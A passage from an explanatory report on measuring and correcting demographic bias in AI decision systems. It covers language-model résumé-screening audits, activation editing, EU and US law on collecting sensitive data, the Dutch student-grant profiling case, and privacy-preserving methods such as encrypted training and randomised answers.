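Suppose the two averages lie at 3 and 1 along the direction, so the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.3 both move to 2, and the rest of the information in their activations stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this at every layer, for gender as well as race.

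The edit resembles the remedy in the salary example, which gave everyone the average value of s. Finding the direction requires group labels, but applying the edit doesn't require knowing a new applicant's group. The labelled prompts came from a 2023 study by Alex Tamkin and colleagues, in which a language model wrote short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. None of the prompts described a real person, and Karvonen and Marks don't state how many they used.

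They tested the edit on four open-weight models. The table shows each model's recommendation rate for Black candidates minus its rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. In the college test, the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory).

| Model | Names, short prompt | Names, realistic prompt | Names, after editing | Colleges, realistic prompt | Colleges, after editing |
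|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

The college results are more impressive because the direction came from prompts that marked race by name. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but if those differences had caused the gap, an edit aimed at race would probably not have closed it.

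As a side effect, the edit lowered scores on a standard test of general knowledge by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Before the edit, Gemma-3 12B recommended 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards it recommended 67% of both. Both rates rose, so the edit must have changed more than the influence of race. With Mistral, the rates were 34% and 46% before the edit and about 33% for both groups afterwards. An employer who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't make such an edit and has to rely on the company that runs the model.

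### Audits of newer models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real American job advertisements and compared 24,024 pairs of candidates per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

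The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced white candidates 2.1 points more often than Black candidates. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The oldest model also favoured men, while most of the others favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

A small average gap can hide many unequal decisions. Changing the name altered GPT-3.5-turbo's decision in 1,396 pairs, favouring the white candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443. The difference, 510, is 2.1% of all pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the name altered the decision in 15% of pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. Some of the changes may have been reactions to particular names rather than to race.

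Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training first pushed the models past neutrality and then brought them closer to it. That is plausible, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend. The prompts also left out the company culture and strict selection that produced large gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study, so a model that passed this audit might still fail with a more realistic prompt.

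### Does removing names help?

Many employers remove names from résumés before screening them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested what 18 language models could still infer from résumés without names. They used a language model to write one such résumé for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian).

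The models Tan and colleagues tested could identify both attributes almost perfectly. Their F1 scores, which reach 1 when every guess is right, were between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. Human volunteers did about as well.

Removing more of the résumé helped hide gender. Gemini 3 Flash's F1 score for gender fell from 0.98 to 0.47 when only languages were left. Its score for ethnicity stayed at about 0.97 until languages were removed too, then fell to 0.13. Because Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, the experiment can't show whether volunteering at a mosque would have revealed ethnicity on a résumé that listed no languages.

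The models also treated the groups differently. In one test, they chose between a résumé with the added details and the same résumé without them. Every group should have had a win rate of 50%, but the gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6.5 percentage points across models. Chinese men usually had the highest win rate and Indian candidates the lowest. When the models scored each résumé separately, Malay women ranked lowest. Asking for an explanation first slightly increased the average gap in both tests, but the effect varied by model.

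Some of the details might matter to an employer. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin may be useful in a country where about three quarters of people are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. But the groups ranked similarly in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, so relevance to the job probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Removing names therefore doesn't make a model's decisions even-handed. It may still reduce bias, but Tan and colleagues didn't run a version with names for comparison. The models in this study tended to favour the country's majority group, while most of those in the American audit favoured a minority, so an employer can't assume a result from one country holds in another.

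### Testing a chatbot without knowing its users

A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know users' race or sex, and most conversations don't end in a decision such as "approve" or "refuse". *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that OpenAI researchers devised for this situation. At the time, OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the opening messages of real chats and generated replies as if the user had a typically male or typically female name.

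A second language model compared the replies without knowing which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Replies vary at random, so the researchers calculated

net harm = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reverse-stereotyped pairs.

Suppose a chatbot asked for project ideas suggests either teaching or engineering. If it suggests teaching to 60% of women and 40% of men, then in 36% of random pairs of one woman and one man, the woman gets teaching and the man gets engineering, which matches the stereotype (0.6 × 0.6). Another 16% reverse it (0.4 × 0.4), so the net harm is 20 percentage points. If the chatbot suggests teaching half the time to everyone, both rates are 25% and the net harm is zero.

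In a random sample of English messages, harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs. They were more common when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo and below 1% for the other models. Eloundou and colleagues also found that the bias was 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers. The second model's judgements agreed closely with those of human raters on gender, but less closely on race.

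OpenAI still used a version of this test in its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6. The test has over 600 prompts and compares only male and female names. The company chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and it divides the result by 10 to estimate the bias in ordinary use. A newer model could have different weaknesses, which these prompts might miss.

Names are also only one clue, and OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* acknowledges that many users don't share theirs and that other information probably affects the replies too. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of such information with artificial conversations based on 50 scenarios. In one version, each user message hints at race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a food or a hobby. In another, neutral details replace the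 hints.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that conclusions about the same group depended on whether the clue to a user's group was a name, an explicit statement or a chat history. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the same point in its title. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* also suggests that models don't connect a user's name or chat history with their internal representation of an explicitly stated group. If so, an edit based on one kind of clue could fail for another, even though the edit by Karvonen and Marks carried over from names to colleges.

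### What artificial examples can't show

Žliobaitė's claim holds for language models in a weaker form. In all of these experiments, researchers needed examples marked by group to find the bias, and Karvonen and Marks also needed them to correct it. But people can write such examples themselves, so no applicant or user has to disclose anything. Someone must still have found out which names or colleges are common in which group, much as the proxies chosen with domain knowledge depended on other people's data.

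Comparing two résumés that differ only in a name is a form of the twin test, so it misses indirect discrimination. Suppose a model rejects everyone who has spent a year out of work and accepts everyone else. Changing the name never changes the decision, so the test finds no gap. If 10% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants have spent a year out of work, the model accepts 90% of the men and 70% of the women. Editing out the model's representation of gender wouldn't help if the model still rejected everyone with such a break. To discover the gap, the developer needs to know how often real men and women take these breaks.

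Artificial candidates also have no job performance to measure. Equalized odds and calibration depend on actual outcomes, so a developer can't check either with invented résumés. Identical treatment may be a mistake when the same words mean different things for different groups, as with the family histories in the colorectal cancer data.

Another limitation is that Tan and colleagues deliberately used stereotypes as markers. They say their results measure how vulnerable models are to obvious clues, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. Many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black name and didn't attend a historically Black college, and a model may treat them differently from the study's invented candidates.

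These limits matter when real applicants complain. Workday's software screens job applicants for many large companies. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California let class-action claims against the company go ahead. The plaintiffs say its screening was biased against women, older people and Black people. Invented résumés could show whether an applicant's name affects the software's output, but only records of real applicants can show how many people from each group it turned away.

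## What do privacy and credit law let a developer collect?

Employers and lenders can record applicants' protected attributes only if the law allows it. In July 2026, the European Union gave developers broader permission to use data on characteristics such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. The United States moved in the opposite direction that month, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped treating indirect discrimination as a breach of the main federal law against discrimination in lending. American lenders still can't ask most applicants about race or sex.

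### Europe's special categories

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, including collecting it. Article 9 prohibits processing "special categories" of data. These are data revealing someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

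Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including ethnic origin but not sex or age. A bank that wants to compare its decisions about men and women needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds and must collect no more data than the purpose requires. To compare ethnic groups, it also needs one of the ten exceptions in Article 9.

The ban probably also covers guessing people's ethnicity. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner can count as processing special category data, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a bank that estimated applicants' ethnicity from their surnames, as American regulators do, would need an exception.

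The most obvious exception is explicit consent. The Dutch legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2023 that consent often doesn't work for organisations that want to test an AI system for discrimination. Consent is valid only if people give it freely, and a job applicant may fear that refusing will count against them. Even when consent is valid, the employer gets data only on the people who agree, who may differ from those who refuse.

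Another exception covers legal claims, but a routine search for bias that nobody has complained about is not a legal claim. Preventing discrimination is plainly in the public interest, but the exception for "substantial public interest" applies only where an EU or national law provides for the processing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the GDPR prohibited this use of special category data in many circumstances, and they set out the arguments for and against a new exception.

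### A new exception for bias

The EU wrote such an exception into its AI Act of 2024. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for recruitment and credit scoring, to look for biases in their data and take measures against them. The exception in Article 10(5) accompanied this duty, as van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. The exception let these providers process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

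Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it six days earlier and inserted a broader exception, Article 4a.

The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and both providers and deployers of every other AI system or model. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act in full. Under the Act, a provider is roughly whoever develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer is whoever uses it at work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer. Even if the provider tested the scores carefully, the bank might choose a cut-off that creates a large gap between ethnic groups, and it can now use ethnicity data to check for one.

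The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. The bias must be of a kind that is likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The developer must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
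- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

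Much of the technical debate about blind models bears on whether a developer meets the first condition. An employer that wants to know whether names influence a language model can invent résumés, so it would struggle to justify collecting real applicants' ethnicity for that purpose. It would have a better case if it wanted to know whether rejecting people with career breaks affects one ethnic group more than others, because invented résumés can't show that. A bank could support its case with the method that combines its own records with a census. If the combined data are consistent with a gap of 30 percentage points in either direction, the bank clearly hasn't answered the question with other data.

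Article 4a's deletion requirement is harder to reconcile with good practice. Ghosh and colleagues advise developers to keep collecting demographic data because a model's fairness can change over time, but a bank that corrects a bias this year must delete the ethnicity data it used. To test the model again next year, it must show strict necessity again and collect new data.

The ban on sharing may also hinder outside audits. Article 4a does not specify whether an auditor working for the developer counts as another party, although encryption might let the auditor work without seeing the data.

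Providers of high-risk systems will have to look for bias starting on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The permission already applies, so providers have more than 16 months to prepare. Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for anyone else to detect or correct bias.

### What the data protection authorities changed

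The European Commission's draft of Article 4a was looser. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, supported extending the exception in principle but wanted narrower wording. They accepted that uncorrected bias could harm more people than testing for it would, and that no list of high-risk systems could cover every system that might cause serious harm.

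| Request in January 2026 | Final text in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require strict necessity. The draft said "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. | "Strictly necessary" for everyone |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow the processing only where the likely harm from bias is serious enough to justify it. | Limited to bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination |
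| Give examples of other systems that might need such data. | One example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
| Make clear whether developers of other systems have a duty to look for bias. | They have no such duty |

The final text only partly meets the second request, because it has no separate test of how serious a bias must be. Freedom from discrimination is itself a fundamental right in the EU, so a developer could argue that almost any unjustified gap between ethnic groups qualifies, however small. The strict necessity requirement may partly make up for this, since a minor bias is a weak reason for collecting thousands of people's religion or health data.

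The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that the rest of the GDPR applies in full to anyone who relies on the exception, and that data protection authorities would supervise them. For instance, a developer must still tell people why it wants their data.

### Does "detection and correction" include training?

Testing a model's decisions for bias clearly counts as detection under Article 4a. The article doesn't name fairness-aware training, but its wording supports including it. Correcting a biased model usually means changing the model, and a penalty on the gap between groups does this during fitting.

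Other parts of the Act also suggest that developers may use special category data for training. The amended Article 10(1) applies the conditions in Article 4a(1) to training, validation and testing data sets. The Act defines training data as data for fitting a system's learnable parameters, and a fairness penalty needs the protected attribute during that fitting. For high-risk systems that involve no training, Article 10(6) applies the conditions only to testing data. This distinction would make little sense if developers could use special category data only for tests.

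For systems that aren't high-risk, Article 4a also refers to "possible biases", so a developer probably doesn't have to prove that a model is biased before training a fairer one.

The strict necessity requirement could still rule out training on the attribute in some cases. In the simulations of American tax audits, changing what the model predicted greatly reduced the number of Black taxpayers selected, without using race data in training. A developer with a similar option might be allowed to use ethnicity only to measure the result. Another might be limited to data from a sample of people, given Tomar's evidence that 10% of the labels are often enough to choose a method in an audit.

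The deletion condition suits a model that uses ethnicity only in training. The developer fits and tests the model, then deletes the data, and new applicants never have to state their ethnicity. A group-aware model needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it is in use, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion condition. Article 4a therefore fits Žliobaitė's proposal better than it fits separate thresholds for each group, which may also be direct discrimination because they treat applicants differently by ethnicity.

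### American lenders usually can't ask

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and the CFPB's Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. Its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders, with some exceptions, to ask about a loan applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Age is not on this list, so lenders can ask for it.

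The largest exception is for mortgages. Lenders must ask applicants for a home loan about their race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor discrimination. A similar requirement covers the principal owners of small businesses that apply for credit. Lenders must comply with the CFPB's revised rule on small-business data by 1 January 2028.

American mortgage lending is closest to the second of the three rules that Kelley and colleagues compared, under which lenders collect gender but can't use it as a feature. Car loans, credit cards and personal loans are closest to the third, under which lenders can't collect gender at all.

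A lender outside the mortgage market may still ask about race or sex for a "self-test". It must tell applicants that they don't have to answer, that it is checking its compliance with ECOA, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the lender must design and use the test specifically to check its compliance, and the test must produce information not already in its loan files. Using the answers to train the next model would probably go beyond that purpose.

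Mortgage lenders already have data on protected attributes, but it isn't clear that they can train with it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) bars lenders from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it. A lender could argue that fitting a model to old loans is not part of any new applicant's transaction. A regulator could reply that lenders use the model to decide those transactions, so race has influenced them. The law firm Winthrop & Weinstine's summary of the 2026 amendments, *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B* (2026), mentions no change to this provision.

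### Removing the reason to look

For decades, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. Suppose a personal-loan company refuses graduates of certain high schools and therefore turns away many more Black applicants than white ones. Under this test, the company could violate ECOA without intending to discriminate, unless it could justify the policy. The amended rule, which took effect on 21 July 2026, states that ECOA does not provide for the test.

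According to Winthrop & Weinstine, the CFPB reasoned that ECOA lacks the wording about effects found in other discrimination statutes, and that the original rule relied only on the legislative history of the 1976 amendments. The CFPB received about 64,500 public comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026).

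A blind model is hard to challenge under the new rule. It treats applicants with the same features identically, so a complainant has to show that the lender chose those features in order to discriminate. The CFPB no longer reads ECOA as prohibiting indirect discrimination that arises by accident through unnoticed proxies, so lenders have less reason to check their models for it.

A lender may even have a reason not to estimate its applicants' race. The results of a proper self-test are privileged if the lender corrects any likely violation, which means that regulators and applicants generally can't use them to prove a violation of ECOA. But a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not count as a self-test. A lender that estimated race from the names and addresses in its files and found a large gap could be creating evidence against itself, perhaps for a case under another law.

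The amendment may also have narrowed lenders' permission to ask about protected attributes. The self-test exception covers tests of compliance with ECOA and Regulation B. If neither now prohibits indirect discrimination, a test only for indirect discrimination may no longer qualify. A lender could argue that it still needs to measure gaps between groups because a gap can indicate intentional discrimination, which remains illegal. This argument is plausible, but a cautious legal department might prefer not to rely on it.

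Regulators are also checking less for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB has told Congress it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred fair lending examinations.

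### What other American law still requires

Home loans remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims. Home lenders, which must record applicants' race, therefore still have a federal reason to study that data. Most other lenders can't ask about race and have now lost the main federal reason to estimate it.

Husch Blackwell notes that the CFPB's rule also leaves state discrimination laws and private lawsuits in place. A lender that operates nationally may have to meet the strictest state law. Private plaintiffs can still ask a court to read ECOA differently from the CFPB, although appeals courts have not settled the question. Winthrop & Weinstine warns banks that a future administration could take a different view of disparate impact and examine decisions made under the present rule. A careful lender may therefore keep testing its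 models for indirect discrimination.

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB over the rule in a federal court in Washington. In their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), they argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and the courts. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell statistical analysis or software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). They presumably have a commercial interest too, since lenders with no legal reason to look for disparities may stop paying for help in finding them.

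The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, so lenders are operating under it now. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the judge has scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court might well agree with the CFPB, because ECOA lacks the language that usually supports disparate-impact claims.

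### How much of the conflict remains?

The table compares the two systems for a lender that wants to check or correct a model used for consumer loans.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Can it ask about race or ethnicity? | Yes, if strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias | Only for mortgages, self-tests and a few other purposes |
| Can it ask about sex? | Yes, under ordinary data protection rules | Only for the same purposes as race |
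| Can it ask about age? | Yes, under ordinary data protection rules | Yes |
| Can it train with race or ethnicity? | Probably, under the conditions in Article 4a | Unclear, even for mortgages |
| Is indirect racial discrimination unlawful? | Yes | Yes for home loans under federal law; disputed for other loans |

In Europe, privacy law restricts the data that a developer needs to comply with discrimination law. In American lending, the ban on asking applicants about race is itself part of discrimination law. It is meant to stop lenders from using race, but it also stops most of them from measuring how their decisions affect each race.

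Žliobaitė and Custers found that guaranteeing non-discrimination requires sensitive data, which conflicts with data minimisation. Article 4a removes much of the legal part of this conflict for AI developers in the EU, because a developer that can show it needs ethnicity data no longer has to rely on consent or wait for a national law. Minimisation also only limits organisations to the data they need for a purpose, and if Žliobaitė and Custers are right, correcting a biased model requires the protected attribute.

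Their algebra could help a developer make that case, because it shows that collecting more data without the attribute doesn't correct a blind model's weights. But a regulator could point to the blind methods that improved results for the worst-off group on some datasets and ask whether the developer had tried them. Whether the attribute is strictly necessary will therefore depend on the kind of fairness the developer is pursuing. A developer who wants to close a gap in approval rates between two ethnic groups has a much stronger case than one who wants reasonably accurate predictions for every group.

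The practical part of the conflict is harder to remove by legislation. Most European lenders have no data on applicants' ethnicity, and Article 4a does not let them require applicants to provide it. People who have experienced discrimination may be the least willing to answer. Using the exception is also voluntary for most developers, so a company that prefers not to know how its model treats ethnic minorities can choose not to collect the data, unless its system is high-risk and the duty to examine bias has begun to apply.

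## Can a developer use the attribute without holding it?

A European lender with no record of its applicants' ethnicity could still find out how its decisions affect each ethnic group. Another organisation may already have their ethnicity data, or applicants may be willing to supply it in a form the lender can't read.

### A third party that holds the data

Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, proposed leaving protected attributes with a trusted third party. According to the summary in Privacy International's *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*, the third party stores the data needed to discover discrimination and can also build fairness constraints into a model.

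A bank can test a lending model without holding its applicants' ethnicity by sending a third party a list of applicants and its decision on each. The third party looks up each applicant's ethnicity, calculates the approval rate for each group and returns only those rates. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet, in *Fairness versus Privacy*, suggest that a national statistics office or a non-governmental organisation could do this.

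Totals can still reveal an individual's race. If the bank asks how many of 51 named applicants are Black, then asks about 50 of them, the difference shows whether the remaining person is Black. The third party therefore has to round its totals, refuse questions about small groups or limit the number of questions.

Training requires more contact with the third party than testing does. The bank might submit one version of its model after another until the gap is small enough, or the third party might fit the model itself. In *Blind Justice*, Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018) object that people must still disclose their attributes to somebody, who could be hacked, and that the developer has to reveal its model, which may be a trade secret. The second objection is weaker when the bank only wants a test, because the third party then needs the decisions but not the model.

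### The Dutch student grants

A third party helped to expose discrimination by DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Larger grants are available to students who live away from their parents, and DUO checks whether they really do. From 2012 to 2023 it gave each of these students a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents scored higher. Staff then picked students from the list for home visits. Students who failed the check had to repay money, and DUO could fine them.

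The profile was a set of fixed rules, not a trained model, but it also did not use migration background. In 2023 lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they were defending had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias. The consultancy PwC investigated, but it had no data on students' backgrounds. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) told parliament that PwC had instead used the share of people with a migration background in each student's neighbourhood.

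Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, had data on where students and their parents were born. It linked this information to DUO's records and gave DUO and Algorithm Audit only totals. They requested totals for 1,401 groups of students, such as vocational students aged 19 or 20 (Algorithm Audit, *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen*, 2024). The office rounded the figures to the nearest ten and reported only on groups of more than 10 people.

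The table shows the share of students at each stage who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was.

| Stage | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All students with the grant | 22.0% | 39% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 36.0% | 37.7% |
| Picked by staff for a check | 63.2% | 69.1% |

In 2014 the profile rated students with a non-European background as high risk 2.0 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff picked 2,810 of the 248,650 students for a check, including about 3.2% of those with a non-European background and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin, a ratio of 6.2.

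The totals also showed which criteria were proxies. In 2014, 63.3% of students on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Students with a non-European background were also more likely to live near their parents. Age had the opposite effect, because they tended to be older and the profile gave older students lower scores.

The profile explains only part of the disparity. In 2019 it rated students with a non-European background as high risk 0.9 times as often as students of Dutch origin, partly because DUO often had no address for the parents of students born outside Europe and the profile classed those students' risk as unknown. Yet staff picked students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often. Even among students the profile had rated high risk in 2014, the ratio was 5.5. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice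 by individual officials and suggested that work instructions might have contributed, for example by excluding student houses from home visits. It did not investigate how the bias in the selection by staff arose.

The random samples were too small to show whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. But these students were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found nothing wrong.

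The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before the linked figures arrived. In its *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), the Ministerie van OCW told parliament that these figures suggested an even stronger skew than PwC had found, although the two methods were not directly comparable.

That October, a court threw out the evidence against one student because DUO's selection process had been indirectly discriminatory. The minister then decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the process between 2012 and June 2023. Ministerie van OCW's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs* puts the number of students at about 10,000 and the cost at €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. The minister accepted that some students who had deliberately cheated would also get their money back.

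DUO switched to random checks in 2023, and the ministry plans to test the criteria for any new profile against migration background. In 2026, a state commission advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services, according to Cursor's *State Commission*.

Totals like these could also help an agency design a fairer profile. Statistics Netherlands supplied figures on students' origins for 180 combinations of education, age and distance. Any rule that uses only these three facts treats everyone in a combination alike, so DUO could have estimated how often a new rule of this kind would rate each group as high risk, without knowing any student's origin. This wouldn't work for a model with hundreds of features, because most combinations would contain too few people to report.

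In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without the totals. Their open-source tool repeatedly splits the students into clusters to find one with an unusually high share of high-risk ratings, then checks the result on separate data. The cluster it found contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which fits the groups the profile had harmed.

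This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the profile scored students on exactly these facts, so a cluster of high scorers would look much the same whatever their origin. Holstege and colleagues needed the totals to show that migration background was involved, and they present the tool only as a starting point for human experts.

### Training on encrypted attributes

Kilbertus and colleagues propose a method in which only the applicant sees the protected attribute. Each applicant splits the value into two numbers that are meaningless on their own, then sends one to the developer and the other to a regulator.

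A simplified version uses only the digits 0 to 9. An applicant in group 1 picks a random digit, say 7, and sends it to the regulator. The applicant then subtracts 7 from 1 to get −6, adds 10 to bring it back into range, and sends the result, 4, to the developer. Either digit alone reveals nothing about the group, because it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. But the two digits add up to 11, and the last digit of that sum, 1, is the applicant's group.

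The developer and the regulator can also calculate with these numbers without combining any one person's two digits. Suppose applicants in groups 1, 0 and 1 pick the digits 7, 2 and 5. The regulator receives these digits, which add up to 14, and the developer receives 4, 8 and 6, which add up to 18. The two totals add up to 32, and the last digit, 2, is the number of applicants in group 1.

Training uses the same principle, with much larger numbers and extra steps for multiplication:

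1. Applicants give the developer their ordinary features and outcomes, and split their protected attribute between the developer and the regulator.
2. The developer's and regulator's computers jointly calculate how each feature varies with group. The result stays split between them.
3. They adjust the model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors, and increase a penalty for as long as the model exceeds the fairness limit.
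4. The developer receives the finished model, and the regulator receives a short code that identifies the model without revealing its weights.

The fairness limit comes from Zafar and colleagues, so the finished model doesn't need a new applicant's group as an input. The code prevents the developer from quietly switching models. If a rejected applicant complains, the regulator can check that the developer's model matches the code and reproduces the decision.

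Encryption makes training much slower but still practical. On a laptop, ten passes through the data took 1 minute for 512 people, 43 minutes for 16,384 and 111 minutes for 65,536. Checking a finished model took less than a second. Kilbertus and colleagues found that accuracy stayed within 4% of a standard fairness method, but they measured this with an unencrypted program that imitated the encrypted arithmetic.

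The method did worst on COMPAS, where it was used to limit the gap for seven protected attributes at once. One of these attributes applied to only 10 people in the training data. As the limit tightened, the model tended to give everyone the same negative prediction, which technically closes every gap.

The privacy guarantee assumes that the developer and the regulator follow the procedure and don't collude. If they compared their numbers, they could read everyone's attribute. The developer might also guess some people's ethnicity from their other features. Applicants can encrypt those features too, which roughly doubles the computation, but then the developer can't explore the data for problems such as the unreliable family histories in the colorectal cancer study.

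Encrypted training is consistent with Žliobaitė's claim, which is about what the learning algorithm can access, because the algorithm uses the protected attribute throughout training. But Žliobaitė and Custers also concluded that developers need to collect sensitive personal data. With encrypted training, developers don't need to hold that data in readable form, as long as applicants are willing to supply it.

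### Randomised answers

Applicants can also hide their group by sometimes giving a false answer at random. This requires neither a third party nor encryption. Each applicant privately draws a random number and reports their true group with a known probability π, or the other group otherwise. The lender can't be sure that any answer is true, but it can correct the totals:

estimated number in group 1 = (number reporting group 1 − (1 − π) × everyone) / (2π − 1).

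Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants who tell the truth 75% of the time. The table shows their true groups and the answers the lender would receive on average.

| | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly in group 1 | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Truly in group 0 | 5,400 | 3,600 | 60% |
| Report group 1 | 1,650 | 1,350 | 55% |
| Report group 0 | 4,150 | 2,850 | 59% |

If the lender takes the answers at face value, it sees a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 20, because most people who report group 1 are really in group 0. Applying the formula to the 5,800 approved applicants gives

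(1,650 − 0.25 × 5,800) / 0.5 = 400,

which is correct. The same calculation for the 4,200 refused applicants gives 600, so the corrected approval rate for group 1 is 40%.

Real answers vary around these averages, so the estimated approval rate has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points for group 0 and 4.6 points for group 1. The false answers come from all 10,000 applicants, so they distort a small group's total far more in proportion to its size. If group 1 had only 100 members, 40 of them approved, the estimated number of approvals would have a standard error of 67, and the formula would give a negative count more than a quarter of the time.

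Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, extend the method to any number of groups, k. Each person gives the true answer with probability

π = e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε),

and each of the false answers with probability 1 / (k − 1 + e^ε). A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The example above has two groups and e^ε = 3, so a given answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other.

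They also prove a limit on the error when measuring the equalized odds gap. With high probability, the error is at most proportional to

C² / (m² × √n),

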